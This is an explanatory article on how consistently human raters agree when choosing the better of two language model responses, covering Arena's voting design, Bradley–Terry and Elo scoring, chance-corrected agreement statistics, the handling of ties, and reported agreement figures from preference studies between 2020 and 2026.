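# Reliability of human pairwise preference judgements of language model outputs across languages and tasks

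## How do people compare two model responses?

A pairwise preference judgement is a person's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. The responses come from language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The person choosing, called the rater, may be a paid worker, an expert or a member of the public. Developers and researchers collect millions of these judgements to rank models and to train new ones to give answers more like the ones raters preferred.

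Researchers ask people to compare responses because much of what users want from an assistant has no answer key. A program can't mark a condolence letter or a holiday plan as easily as a multiple-choice test. People could grade each response on a scale, but one person's seven may be another's five. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly this reason for asking its users only which of two responses is better. That question is easier, but people still disagree on the answer, and the same person may choose differently on another day. The reliability of these choices limits the reliability of any ranking or training set built on them.

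### One comparison, step by step

Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two models at once. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its current name in January 2026 (Arena, 2026).

On Arena, users write their own prompts. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the responses side by side without the models' names. The user reads the responses and votes, or sends follow-up messages to the same two models before deciding. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues describe. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

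The models' names stay hidden so that a company's reputation does not influence the votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names the user can already see do not count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

A careful design also randomises which response goes on the left, because people tend to favour one side. In 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that these votes favoured the left-hand response, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to its ranking formula for each bias. Random placement is a simpler way to handle the first bias, since each model appears on the favoured side about half the time and the advantage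 cancels out in the average, though not in any single vote.

### What the rater can answer

The simplest format is a forced choice between A and B. Every judgement gives a usable result, but raters who cannot tell the responses apart must still pick one, and their picks are recorded the same way as considered choices. A result near 50–50 can therefore mean either that raters had no preference or that they had firm preferences that split evenly.

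Chiang and colleagues gave users two more buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". Without the second, a comparison doesn't show when the winning response was also useless. Ties are difficult to count. Analysts can drop them, but this discards data. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe ties as a notable portion of human comparisons and criticize the chess-style Elo rating for not accounting for them. Analysts can also count a tie as half a win for each side, but this gives the same 60% score to models with quite different records, such as one with 60 wins and 40 losses and another with 20 wins, 80 ties and no losses. A tie button also lets tired raters avoid deciding which response is better.

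In other interfaces, raters mark how much better the preferred response is, often on a scale from "slightly" to "much better". An evaluation tool from NVIDIA has a five-step scale, from a strong preference for A through a tie to a strong preference for B, plus options for "both bad" and skipping. These scales bring back some of the problem that comparison was meant to avoid, because raters who agree that A is better may interpret "slightly" and "strongly" differently. If the analyst then uses a formula that counts only wins and losses, the extra detail is lost, and six raters who slightly prefer A outvote four who think A is much worse.

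### Who the raters are

Paid crowdworkers judge pairs that someone else has prepared, typically for a fixed sum per task. Companies also vet specialists, such as programmers or doctors, for their skills, and these cost far more. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investment research firm's profile of Arena, contrasts Scale AI's workforce, paid by the task, with specialists from Mercor at $60 to $200 an hour. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students use a search engine to check responses before choosing, each pair took three to five minutes. At Mercor's rates, one judgement would cost about $3 to $17.

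In both paid settings, the buyer chooses the prompts, writes the instructions and can send the same pair of responses to several people to see whether they agree. However, payment by the task rewards speed, and crowdworkers judge answers to questions they never had themselves.

Arena's volunteers, by contrast, get free use of the models and ask what they want to know, so they are well placed to say whether an answer helped. But each prompt is usually new, one person sees the two responses, and the site moves on to other models after the vote, so each pair of responses usually gets only one vote. The volunteers also select themselves, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models.

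Some volunteers make no real effort. Chiang and colleagues tested a statistical check that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They ran it on 50 accounts, including 25 they had picked out by hand for sending junk, such as "hi" a hundred times. At one setting, the check flagged 13 of the 25 junk accounts and one of the other 25.

The settings differ greatly in how many conversations each person contributes. Chiang and colleagues list a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which hired crowdworkers to help train an assistant. It contains 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or about 2,400 each on average. Arena's data at the time held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. One crowdworker with unusual taste could skew thousands of judgements in the Anthropic data. No ordinary Arena user could do that, but three votes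 are also far too few to work out a user's taste.

### Ranking models and training them

A ranking of finished models depends only on the average vote across many prompts and raters. Careless votes make that average less accurate, but if the carelessness is random, collecting more votes mostly corrects for it.

Training uses each judgement as a separate example of which of two responses is better. Developers commonly first fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They adjust it until the responses that raters preferred score higher than the ones they rejected, and then train the assistant to write responses that score well. Random mistakes make the training data noisier. A mistake that most raters share is worse, because the reward model will reproduce it and the assistant will then get higher scores for responses that exploit it.

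The two uses overlap. Arena's *How It Works* states that the company shares some user feedback with developers to help them build better models. Developers also test several variants of unreleased models on the site under codenames before deciding what to release, so the votes influence which models reach the public as well as where they rank.

A good deal of money now depends on these comparisons. On 22 November, Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations across the whole platform by June. The larger vote count presumably includes votes from Arena's other leaderboards, such as those for images, video and code, and votes on named models that don't count towards any ranking.

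Arena has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025, and its customers include companies whose models it ranks. Angelopoulos put annualised revenue from these sales at more than $100 million, although Constantin (2026) points out in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use and the income does not recur automatically. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

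### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of a set of votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one model's response to another's. If raters chose model A over model B in 60 comparisons out of 100, A's win rate against B is 60%.

Win rates are hard to compare when there are many models. A model that has faced only weak opponents will have an inflated win rate. There are also too many pairs to collect many votes on each. 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, so even nine million votes, spread evenly, would give only about a hundred per pair. Chiang and colleagues describe how Arena instead directs votes towards the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most.

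The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns many pairwise results into one strength score per model. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

When a and b have equal strengths, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. As a's strength increases relative to b's, the probability approaches one. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on differences between strengths, so the analyst sets one model's strength to zero and measures the others relative to it.

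Arena multiplies and shifts these strengths so that they look like Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, a change that Arena calls "purely cosmetic". The program code that Zhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces from Arena has a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1,000. On that scale the gap between two models is

gap = 400 · log10(win rate / (1 − win rate))

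For a 60% win rate the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, and 400 times that is about 70 points. Other win rates convert in the same way:

| Win rate of the stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |

Using the formula to convert score differences into win rates makes the gaps on a leaderboard look much smaller. In November 2026 the top two text models on Arena, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, had scores of 1,527 and 1,520. That seven-point difference corresponds to a win rate of about 51% for the leader. The model in fifteenth place had 1,493, so the leader should beat it about 55% of the time. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with a score of 1,305, should win more than one in five comparisons against the leader. These conversions are approximate because Arena also adjusts its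 scores for the style of the responses. Since November 2025 Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's position to reflect the uncertainty in the scores.

Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The two score gaps add up to about 140 points, so the formula implies that A beats C about 69% of the time. Actual votes may not follow this pattern. For example, C might specialise in code and do well against A but badly against B. Chiang and colleagues accept that the formula may not fit exactly, and they calculate margins of error with a method that remains valid in large samples even when the fit is inexact.

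Arena first used the Elo method and switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. Elo adjusts the ratings after every game, so the order of the votes affects the result, whereas Bradley–Terry fits all the votes together. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2025) reports a test in which researchers gave several rating systems part of two sets of votes and checked the resulting rankings against the votes they had held back. Glicko, a rating system used in competitive video gaming, gave the most consistent rankings. Bradley–Terry could match the held-back votes well, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Arena's published method partly compensates by giving more weight to votes on pairs that it seldom shows, which removes a distortion but doesn't add any votes for those pairs.

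### Agreement is not correctness

A preference judgement can be unreliable, invalid, or both. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or the same rater on different occasions, judge the same pair. Validity is how well the judgement reflects the quality people use it to measure, such as accuracy or usefulness.

Raters can be perfectly reliable and still prefer a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. It was not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Response A is friendly and well laid out, but it concludes that February 1900 had 29 days because 1900 is divisible by four. Response B gives the correct answer with no explanation. Ten raters who half remember the rule from school all choose A. Ten other raters also choose A, as do the original ten when they are asked again a month later.

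This example is invented, but Chiang and colleagues found that Arena users sometimes overlooked factual errors that the students who fact-checked the responses caught. If the ten raters were voting on a leaderboard, A's model would gain ten wins. If a developer trained a reward model on their votes, it would learn to score the confident mistake above the correct answer. In either case, adding more raters who half-remember the rule in the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain.

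## How is agreement between raters measured?

Researchers measure reliability by showing the same pair of responses to at least two raters, or to one rater twice, and counting how often the judgements match. Arena seldom gets a second vote on the same pair, so the agreement figures come from other studies.

To calculate an agreement score, researchers must decide how to treat ties, how much agreement to attribute to chance, and how to combine judgements from more than two raters. Each decision can change the score substantially.

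### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. In this invented example, two raters judge 100 pairs and may answer A, B or tie:

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 35 | 6 | 5 | 46 |
| Rater 1: B | 6 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| Rater 1: tie | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 14 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 35 + 30 + 5 = 70 of the 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 70%. They prefer opposite outputs on 12 pairs, and on the other 18 one rater calls a tie while the other prefers one output.

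A single percentage doesn't show which answers raters disagree on. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, recommend also calculating agreement for each answer separately. This is the number of pairs for which both raters gave that answer, divided by the average number of times each rater gave it. Agreement is 35/46 (76%) for A, 30/40 (75%) for B and 5/14 (36%) for ties. These two raters mostly agree about which response is better but seldom agree about when to call a tie.

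With more than two raters, "agreement" has several meanings. Suppose four of five raters choose A and one chooses B. The raters are not unanimous, but a majority of 80% chose A. Of the ten possible pairs of raters, six agree, so the average agreement between two raters is 60%. Vanbelle and colleagues describe this pairwise measure as the most common. Counting how often there is a majority makes agreement look highest, because five raters who must choose A or B always produce a majority, even if they choose at random.

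### Allowing for chance

Two raters who guessed without reading the responses would still agree on about half the pairs if they had to choose between A and B, and usually on fewer if they had a third option. So 70% agreement is less impressive with two options than with three.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the usual choice when the same two raters judge every pair. If p_o is the observed raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

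κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. To find p_e, imagine that each rater answers at random but keeps to his or her own overall totals. In the example both raters choose A 46% of the time, so they would both land on A in 0.46 × 0.46 of the pairs. Adding the other two answers gives

p_e = 0.46² + 0.40² + 0.14² ≈ 0.39

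κ = (0.70 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.51

Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The raters here disagree on 30% of pairs and would be expected to disagree on 61% by chance. The observed disagreement is about 49% of the chance level, so kappa is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for any number of raters and estimates chance agreement from their pooled answers. It suits studies in which different people judge different pairs, provided that each pair gets the same number of judgements. It calculates chance agreement differently from Cohen's kappa, although it is known as the version for larger groups. Suppose that one rater chooses A for 70 pairs out of 100, another chooses A for only 30, and they match on 50. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own totals, which gives 42 matches expected by chance and a kappa of 0.14. Fleiss' kappa pools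 their answers into an even split, which gives 50 expected matches and a kappa of zero. In the earlier 100-pair example, both formulas give 0.51 because the two raters have identical totals.

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha pools the raters' answers as Fleiss' kappa does, with a small correction for sample size. Its advantage is that pairs can have different numbers of judgements, which makes it practical when many people each judge a few pairs, although a pair with only one judgement still contributes nothing. In the example, alpha is also 0.51.

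The same formulas apply when one person judges the same pairs twice. Vanbelle and colleagues advise pooling the answers, because one rater has only one set of habits. They also advise leaving enough time between sessions for the rater to forget the first answers.

### Giving partial credit

The formulas so far treat every mismatch alike. A rater who says tie when the other says A counts as just as far off as one who says B. Weighted kappa puts the answers in order and penalises larger gaps more:

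κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij · o_ij) / (Σ w_ij · e_ij)

Here o_ij is the share of pairs on which the first rater gave answer i and the second gave answer j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty. Linear weights set the penalty to the number of steps between the answers, and quadratic weights set it to the square of that number.

When the labels are ordered A, tie, B, raters disagree by one step if one picks a tie and the other picks a response, and by two steps if they pick opposite responses. Quadratic weights count these disagreements as 1 and 4, so the observed weighted disagreement is 0.18 × 1 + 0.12 × 4 = 0.66. By chance, the raters would disagree by one step on about 24% of pairs and by two steps on about 37%, for a weighted disagreement of 1.71. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.66/1.71, or about 0.61. Linear weights give 0.57.

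Researchers mostly use quadratic weights for longer scales, such as five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The penalty for a disagreement then depends only on how many steps apart the two ratings are, which is questionable for preferences. "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" are two steps apart, and so are "A is much better" and a tie, so both disagreements get the same penalty even though the raters prefer different responses only in the first. An answer such as "both are bad" has no place on the scale, so the analyst has to drop it or merge it with the ties.

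### What ties do to the figures

In the example, removing the 23 pairs on which at least one rater called a tie leaves 77 pairs. The raters agree on 65 of these (84%), and Cohen's kappa rises from 0.51 to about 0.69, even though neither rater changed an answer.

Those 23 are probably harder than average, so 84% is the agreement on the easier part of the data. If the study had offered no tie button and the raters had guessed whenever they wanted to call a tie, they would have matched on about half of the 23, and raw agreement would have been about 77%. A study of these two raters could therefore report 70%, 77% or 84%, depending on how it handled ties.

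Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) found the same effect with real raters in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*. They were testing model judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of a person, and needed human judgements to check them against. Six colleagues volunteered to compare 120 pairs of answers, drawn from six models' answers to the same 20 prompts. The raters didn't know which models had written the answers, and they could call a tie.

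Among the five raters whom Casu and colleagues kept, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 across pairs of raters. Casu and colleagues did not ask the volunteers why they called a tie, and acknowledge that written reasons would have shown where each person drew the line between a tie and a preference.

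Casu and colleagues calculated alpha from different labels than the invented example, so the close resemblance between the results is misleading. They recorded each answer as the name of the preferred model or as a tie, which gives seven possible labels instead of three. This makes chance matches rarer, even though a rater looking at any one pair could choose only one of two models or a tie. The five raters agreed with one another 56% of the time, apparently before any correction for chance, and they called ties on 23% of pairs. If their other choices were spread evenly over the six models, chance agreement would be about 15% and the corrected figure about 0.48, close to the published alpha. With the labels A, B and tie, chance agreement would be about 35% and the corrected figure only 0.32.

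Another result from Casu and colleagues supports this reading. They also scored each rater against the other four using A, B and tie, with half credit for a tie against a choice. The average was only 0.34, even though half credit should raise the scores. The 0.68 also seems to depend on using model names as labels. The other percentages imply that two raters who both chose a side agreed about 74% of the time, which would give a kappa of just under 0.5 if the labels were simply A and B. Leaving out ties still raises agreement, but from a lower starting point than the published figures suggest.

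Casu and colleagues excluded the sixth rater because that person matched the others 49% of the time. This made little difference to average agreement, which would be about 54% with all six raters instead of 56%. But removing the rater who agrees least with the others nearly always raises the figure. In a hypothetical case that Vanbelle and colleagues analyse, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rates as normal or abnormal. One marks 12 as abnormal, and the others mark between six and nine. Excluding that obstetrician raises average agreement from 73% to 88% and kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. Agreement figures can't show whether the excluded rater was careless or was the only one to notice a problem. Independent evidence, such as failed attention checks, would be a good reason to exclude a rater.

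### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Kappa can also be very low when raters agree on almost everything. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) had two people check material for a test of whether assistants know when to apply a user's stored preferences. On one question, the first checker accepted all 200 items and the second accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but Cohen's kappa was exactly zero.

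The numerator of Cohen's kappa, p_o − p_e, is zero whenever one rater accepts every item. If the other rater accepts 99.5% of the items, the two agree on 99.5% of them (p_o). The agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 100% × 99.5%, which is also 99.5%.

*I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with preferences. Native speakers compared natural sentences with literal translations of another language's phrasing, like the one in the paper's title. In one set of 50 Japanese pairs, the first rater preferred the natural sentence every time, and the second rater agreed on 70% of the pairs. Kappa was again zero, though the raters disagreed on 15 of 50 pairs here and there was only one disagreement in 200 in the earlier example.

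Kappa also falls when both raters make a few exceptions but choose different ones. On another question in the PairPref check, one person rejected three of 400 items and the other rejected six, with no overlap. Raw agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. Lu and colleagues explain that agreement on the common answer doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions, which is a fair defence of kappa if the check was meant to find bad items.

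Some researchers switch to a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided answers. The simplest is PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. It assumes that chance would spread answers evenly over the k options:

PABAK = (k · p_o − 1) / (k − 1)

In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two checkers each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of −0.011, a PABAK of 0.808 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.894, and does not claim high agreement beyond chance. With two options, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the percentage.

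Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement, depending on how a preference study labels the answers. Suppose that two raters compare a strong model with a weak one, each prefers the strong model 95% of the time, and they agree on 90.4% of pairs. If the analyst records which model won, kappa is about zero, as in *BanTMedQA*. If the analyst instead records whether the left or right response won, and the study placed the responses at random, each label comes up about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is about 0.81 for the same judgements. The higher kappa shows that the raters usually agree on which response is better, which is normally what someone training a reward model wants to know. The kappa near zero shows that they don't agree on when the weak model did better, which matters to anyone looking for that model's strengths.

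### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers describe kappa values using labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical research, most studies still use these labels, although Landis and Koch called the benchmarks arbitrary and meant them for the example in their own paper.

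The 100 pairs in the invented example show how little the labels settle:

| Calculation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, all 100 pairs | 0.51 | Moderate |
| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.57 | Moderate |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.61 | Substantial |
| Cohen's kappa, 77 pairs without ties | 0.69 | Substantial |

Results in real studies also cross these boundaries depending on how agreement is calculated. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which deals with legal reasoning in court decisions, one set of ratings has a kappa of 0.40 ("fair") with linear weights and 0.48 ("moderate") with quadratic weights. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give in India, applies "almost perfect" to PABAK, although Landis and Koch did not design their scale for that statistic. Used this way, the scale would put the *BanTMedQA* checkers on the border of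 "almost perfect", even though their Cohen's kappa is below zero.

The confidence interval for kappa is often wide enough to cover several labels. For the first row of the table, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.65, which runs from "fair" to "substantial". Vanbelle and colleagues advise against the labels partly for this reason, and also because the agreement needed depends on the use. A kappa of 0.5 may be good enough for ranking two models over thousands of prompts, where random disagreements average out, but it would be worrying if each judgement decided which medical answer a patient received.

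### Comparing one study with another

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that kappa values "cannot be compared reliably across studies", which is true when kappa is reported alone. Even within one study, raw agreement and kappa can rank the same two questions differently. Nakai and colleagues scored 50 Portuguese sentence pairs in two ways. When they asked whether both raters preferred the natural sentence, raw agreement was 86% and kappa was 0.45. When they asked whether both preferred it strongly, raw agreement fell to 76% but kappa rose to 0.53. Kappa rose because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which the figures imply was about 75% on the first question and about 50% on the second.

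Two studies' agreement figures can be compared when both report the number of pairs and raters, the answers on offer, and how ties were handled. Both also need to report the exact statistic, any weights, and whether the labels stood for sides or for models. Vanbelle and colleagues add confidence intervals and how often each rater chose each answer, because those frequencies explain a surprisingly low kappa. Researchers who excluded a rater should give the reason and the result with that rater included.

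For two raters, the simplest solution is to print the full table of answers, like the one at the start of this example. When the options are A, B and tie, the table has nine numbers, and a reader can use them to calculate every two-rater statistic described here. Studies with more raters can achieve the same thing by releasing the individual judgements, as Casu and colleagues did.

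## How often do raters agree?

Two people comparing the same pair of responses choose the same one roughly three times in four, excluding ties. When ties count as answers, raw agreement in the studies below ranges from 44% to 67%. Chance-corrected figures vary far more, from below 0.3 to about 0.9. The highest come from datasets whose makers removed conflicting judgements before calculating agreement.

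### The early figures

OpenAI measured agreement while training a model to summarise text (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Its paid raters agreed with one another on 72% of pairs in the training data and 73% in the evaluations, excluding comparisons on which a rater had no preference. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same model, to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest pairs.

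*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening did not bring higher agreement here, although the two groups may have judged different pairs. In the earlier summarisation project, OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so carelessness among paid workers does not fully explain the disagreement.

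Later researchers often compare their figures with those from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. Each person judged at least 20 questions, could skip up to five, and saw a reference solution for some of the mathematics and reasoning questions. The researchers told them to use the tie button sparingly.

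The raters agreed on 63% of first answers and 67% of follow-up answers when ties were counted, and on 81% and 82% when ties were excluded. The paper's abstract gives only the agreement without ties, "over 80%". The published counts suggest that the raters agreed very little about ties. For first answers, the 63% is based on 721 comparisons and the 81% on 479, so 242 comparisons involved a tie. The raters must have agreed on roughly 66 of those, or 27%.

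*Style Over Substance* (2023) also points out that the agreement between people and model judges in MT-Bench's paper drops from about 80% to about 60% when ties and inconsistent judgements are included. It calls 60% "slightly better than random guessing", which is too harsh, because guessing among three possible answers would give about 33% agreement.

Another part of the procedure may have raised agreement. Whenever a rater's choice differed from that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the site showed the rater GPT-4's judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said it was in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their own choice. If the totals include any changed choices, those changes brought the raters' choices closer to GPT-4's and so to each other's.

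### Agreement before filtering

Most preference datasets contain only one combined result per pair, which hides any disagreement between raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual judgements for two of these datasets.

In the first dataset, MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs, marking a tie or a slight or significant preference. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268. In the second, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each response a separate score from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get each rater's preference, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389 over 12,000 pairs, including the pairs with the most disagreement, which NVIDIA had left out of its original release.

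Raters held opposed preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Both figures exclude pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, so the share with any opposition is probably higher. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative.

The 39% figure is the share of output pairs on which four raters did not all agree, so any two raters would disagree less often than that. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of going against the usual choice, two raters will disagree on 18% of pairs, while a group of four will have at least one disagreement on 34%.

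For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA also asked its raters to compare the HelpSteer2 responses directly. Raters first scored each response and then chose one of six answers, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, to discourage neutral answers, but raters could reject both responses as invalid. Before any filtering, weighted kappa was 0.489.

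That is higher than the 0.389 from subtracting scores. A difference is likely because subtraction combines the errors in two scores and turns equal scores into a tie even when the rater has a preference. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The comparison between the two agreement figures is only suggestive because they were calculated on different scales and slightly different sets of pairs.

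### Studies since 2024

Carefully recruited raters still disagree. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with degrees and approval ratings above 99% for earlier online work. They tested 50 of them on ten easy comparisons and hired 16 raters from those who got at least nine right. Four raters then judged each pair. Agreement between each rater and the others averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

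Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, reports 70% agreement among students on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. The 70% came after some effort to focus the students on the same things, by having them first pick the five features of a good answer that they thought most important for each prompt.

Agreement in the 2026 results is no higher than in the early ones. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of raters made the same choice 72.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421, with a 95% interval from 0.335 to 0.505. Leaving out any one rater kept the percentage between 70.2% and 73.8%, so no single rater was responsible for the level of agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.52.

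*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) has the lowest raw agreement, and most of its disagreements again involve ties. People comparing research ideas from language models gave the same answer 44.0% of the time (interval 30% to 58%), but they chose opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In about four-fifths of disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side.

At the other extreme, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's largest collection, reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions helped to judge them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the same six answer options as HelpSteer2-Preference and filtered the judgements before calculating kappa.

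| Date | Source | Raters and pairs | Ties and filtering | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid raters; summaries | No-preference answers left out | 72–73% |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two groups of paid raters | Screening test for the first group only | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| 2023 | Zheng and colleagues | 58 raters; 80 two-part questions | Ties counted | 63% and 67% |
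| 2023 | Zheng and colleagues | The same | Ties left out | 81% and 82% |
| 2024 | *HREF* | 16 screened raters, four per pair | Each rater scored against the others | 67.0% |
| 2024 | *RMB* | Students | Separate questions on helpfulness and harm | 70% and 86% |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | 3–5 raters per pair | No tie option; unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.489 |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Three closest ratings; 7,118 pairs | Filtered | Weighted kappa 0.878 |
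| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four raters per pair; 10,000 pairs | Ties counted; unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 3–5 raters per pair; 12,000 pairs | Differences between scores; unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest ratings of 3–5; 40,476 pairs | No tie option; filtered | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
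| June 2026 | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters per pair; 400 pairs | Three possible answers | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Sept. 2026 | *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Panel of raters | Choice of two | 72.1%; Fleiss' kappa 0.421 |
| Oct. 2026 | *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Research ideas | Ties counted | 44.0% |
| Nov. 2026 | *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Five raters; 120 pairs | Ties counted; sixth rater left out | 56%; alpha 0.47 |

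The rows can't be used to rank raters, because the studies used different formulas and chose different pairs of responses. People agree more easily when one response is plainly better. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people's ratings agreed more on prompts where AI raters had scored the two responses far apart. In the MT-Bench data, agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

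### What the HelpSteer3 filter removes

Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference. They discarded a pair if any rater had called both responses invalid. Otherwise they kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The final label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number.

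Suppose five raters answer −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2. The closest three are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33, so the label is 1, or "response 2 is slightly better". Two of the five raters preferred response 1, but kappa is calculated without their ratings. If the ratings were −3, −3, 3, 3 and 3, the closest three would be identical and agreement would appear perfect.

The two-point rule can only remove pairs with three or four valid ratings. If a pair has five, at least three raters must prefer the same response because the scale has no zero, and ratings on the same side of zero are never more than two points apart.

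This filter guarantees a high kappa. The proof is not in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, but a rough version needs only the published figures. In quadratic-weighted kappa, the observed and chance disagreements are both average squared differences between two ratings. Among three ratings that span at most two points, the worst case is something like 1, 1 and 3. The differences between them are 0, 2 and 2, and the average of their squares is

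(0 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 8/3 ≈ 2.67

For chance, the average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random is twice their variance. The final labels have a standard deviation of 1.95, so this is about 2 × 1.95² ≈ 7.6. Even if every pair in the dataset were a worst case,

κ ≥ 1 − 2.67/7.6 ≈ 0.65

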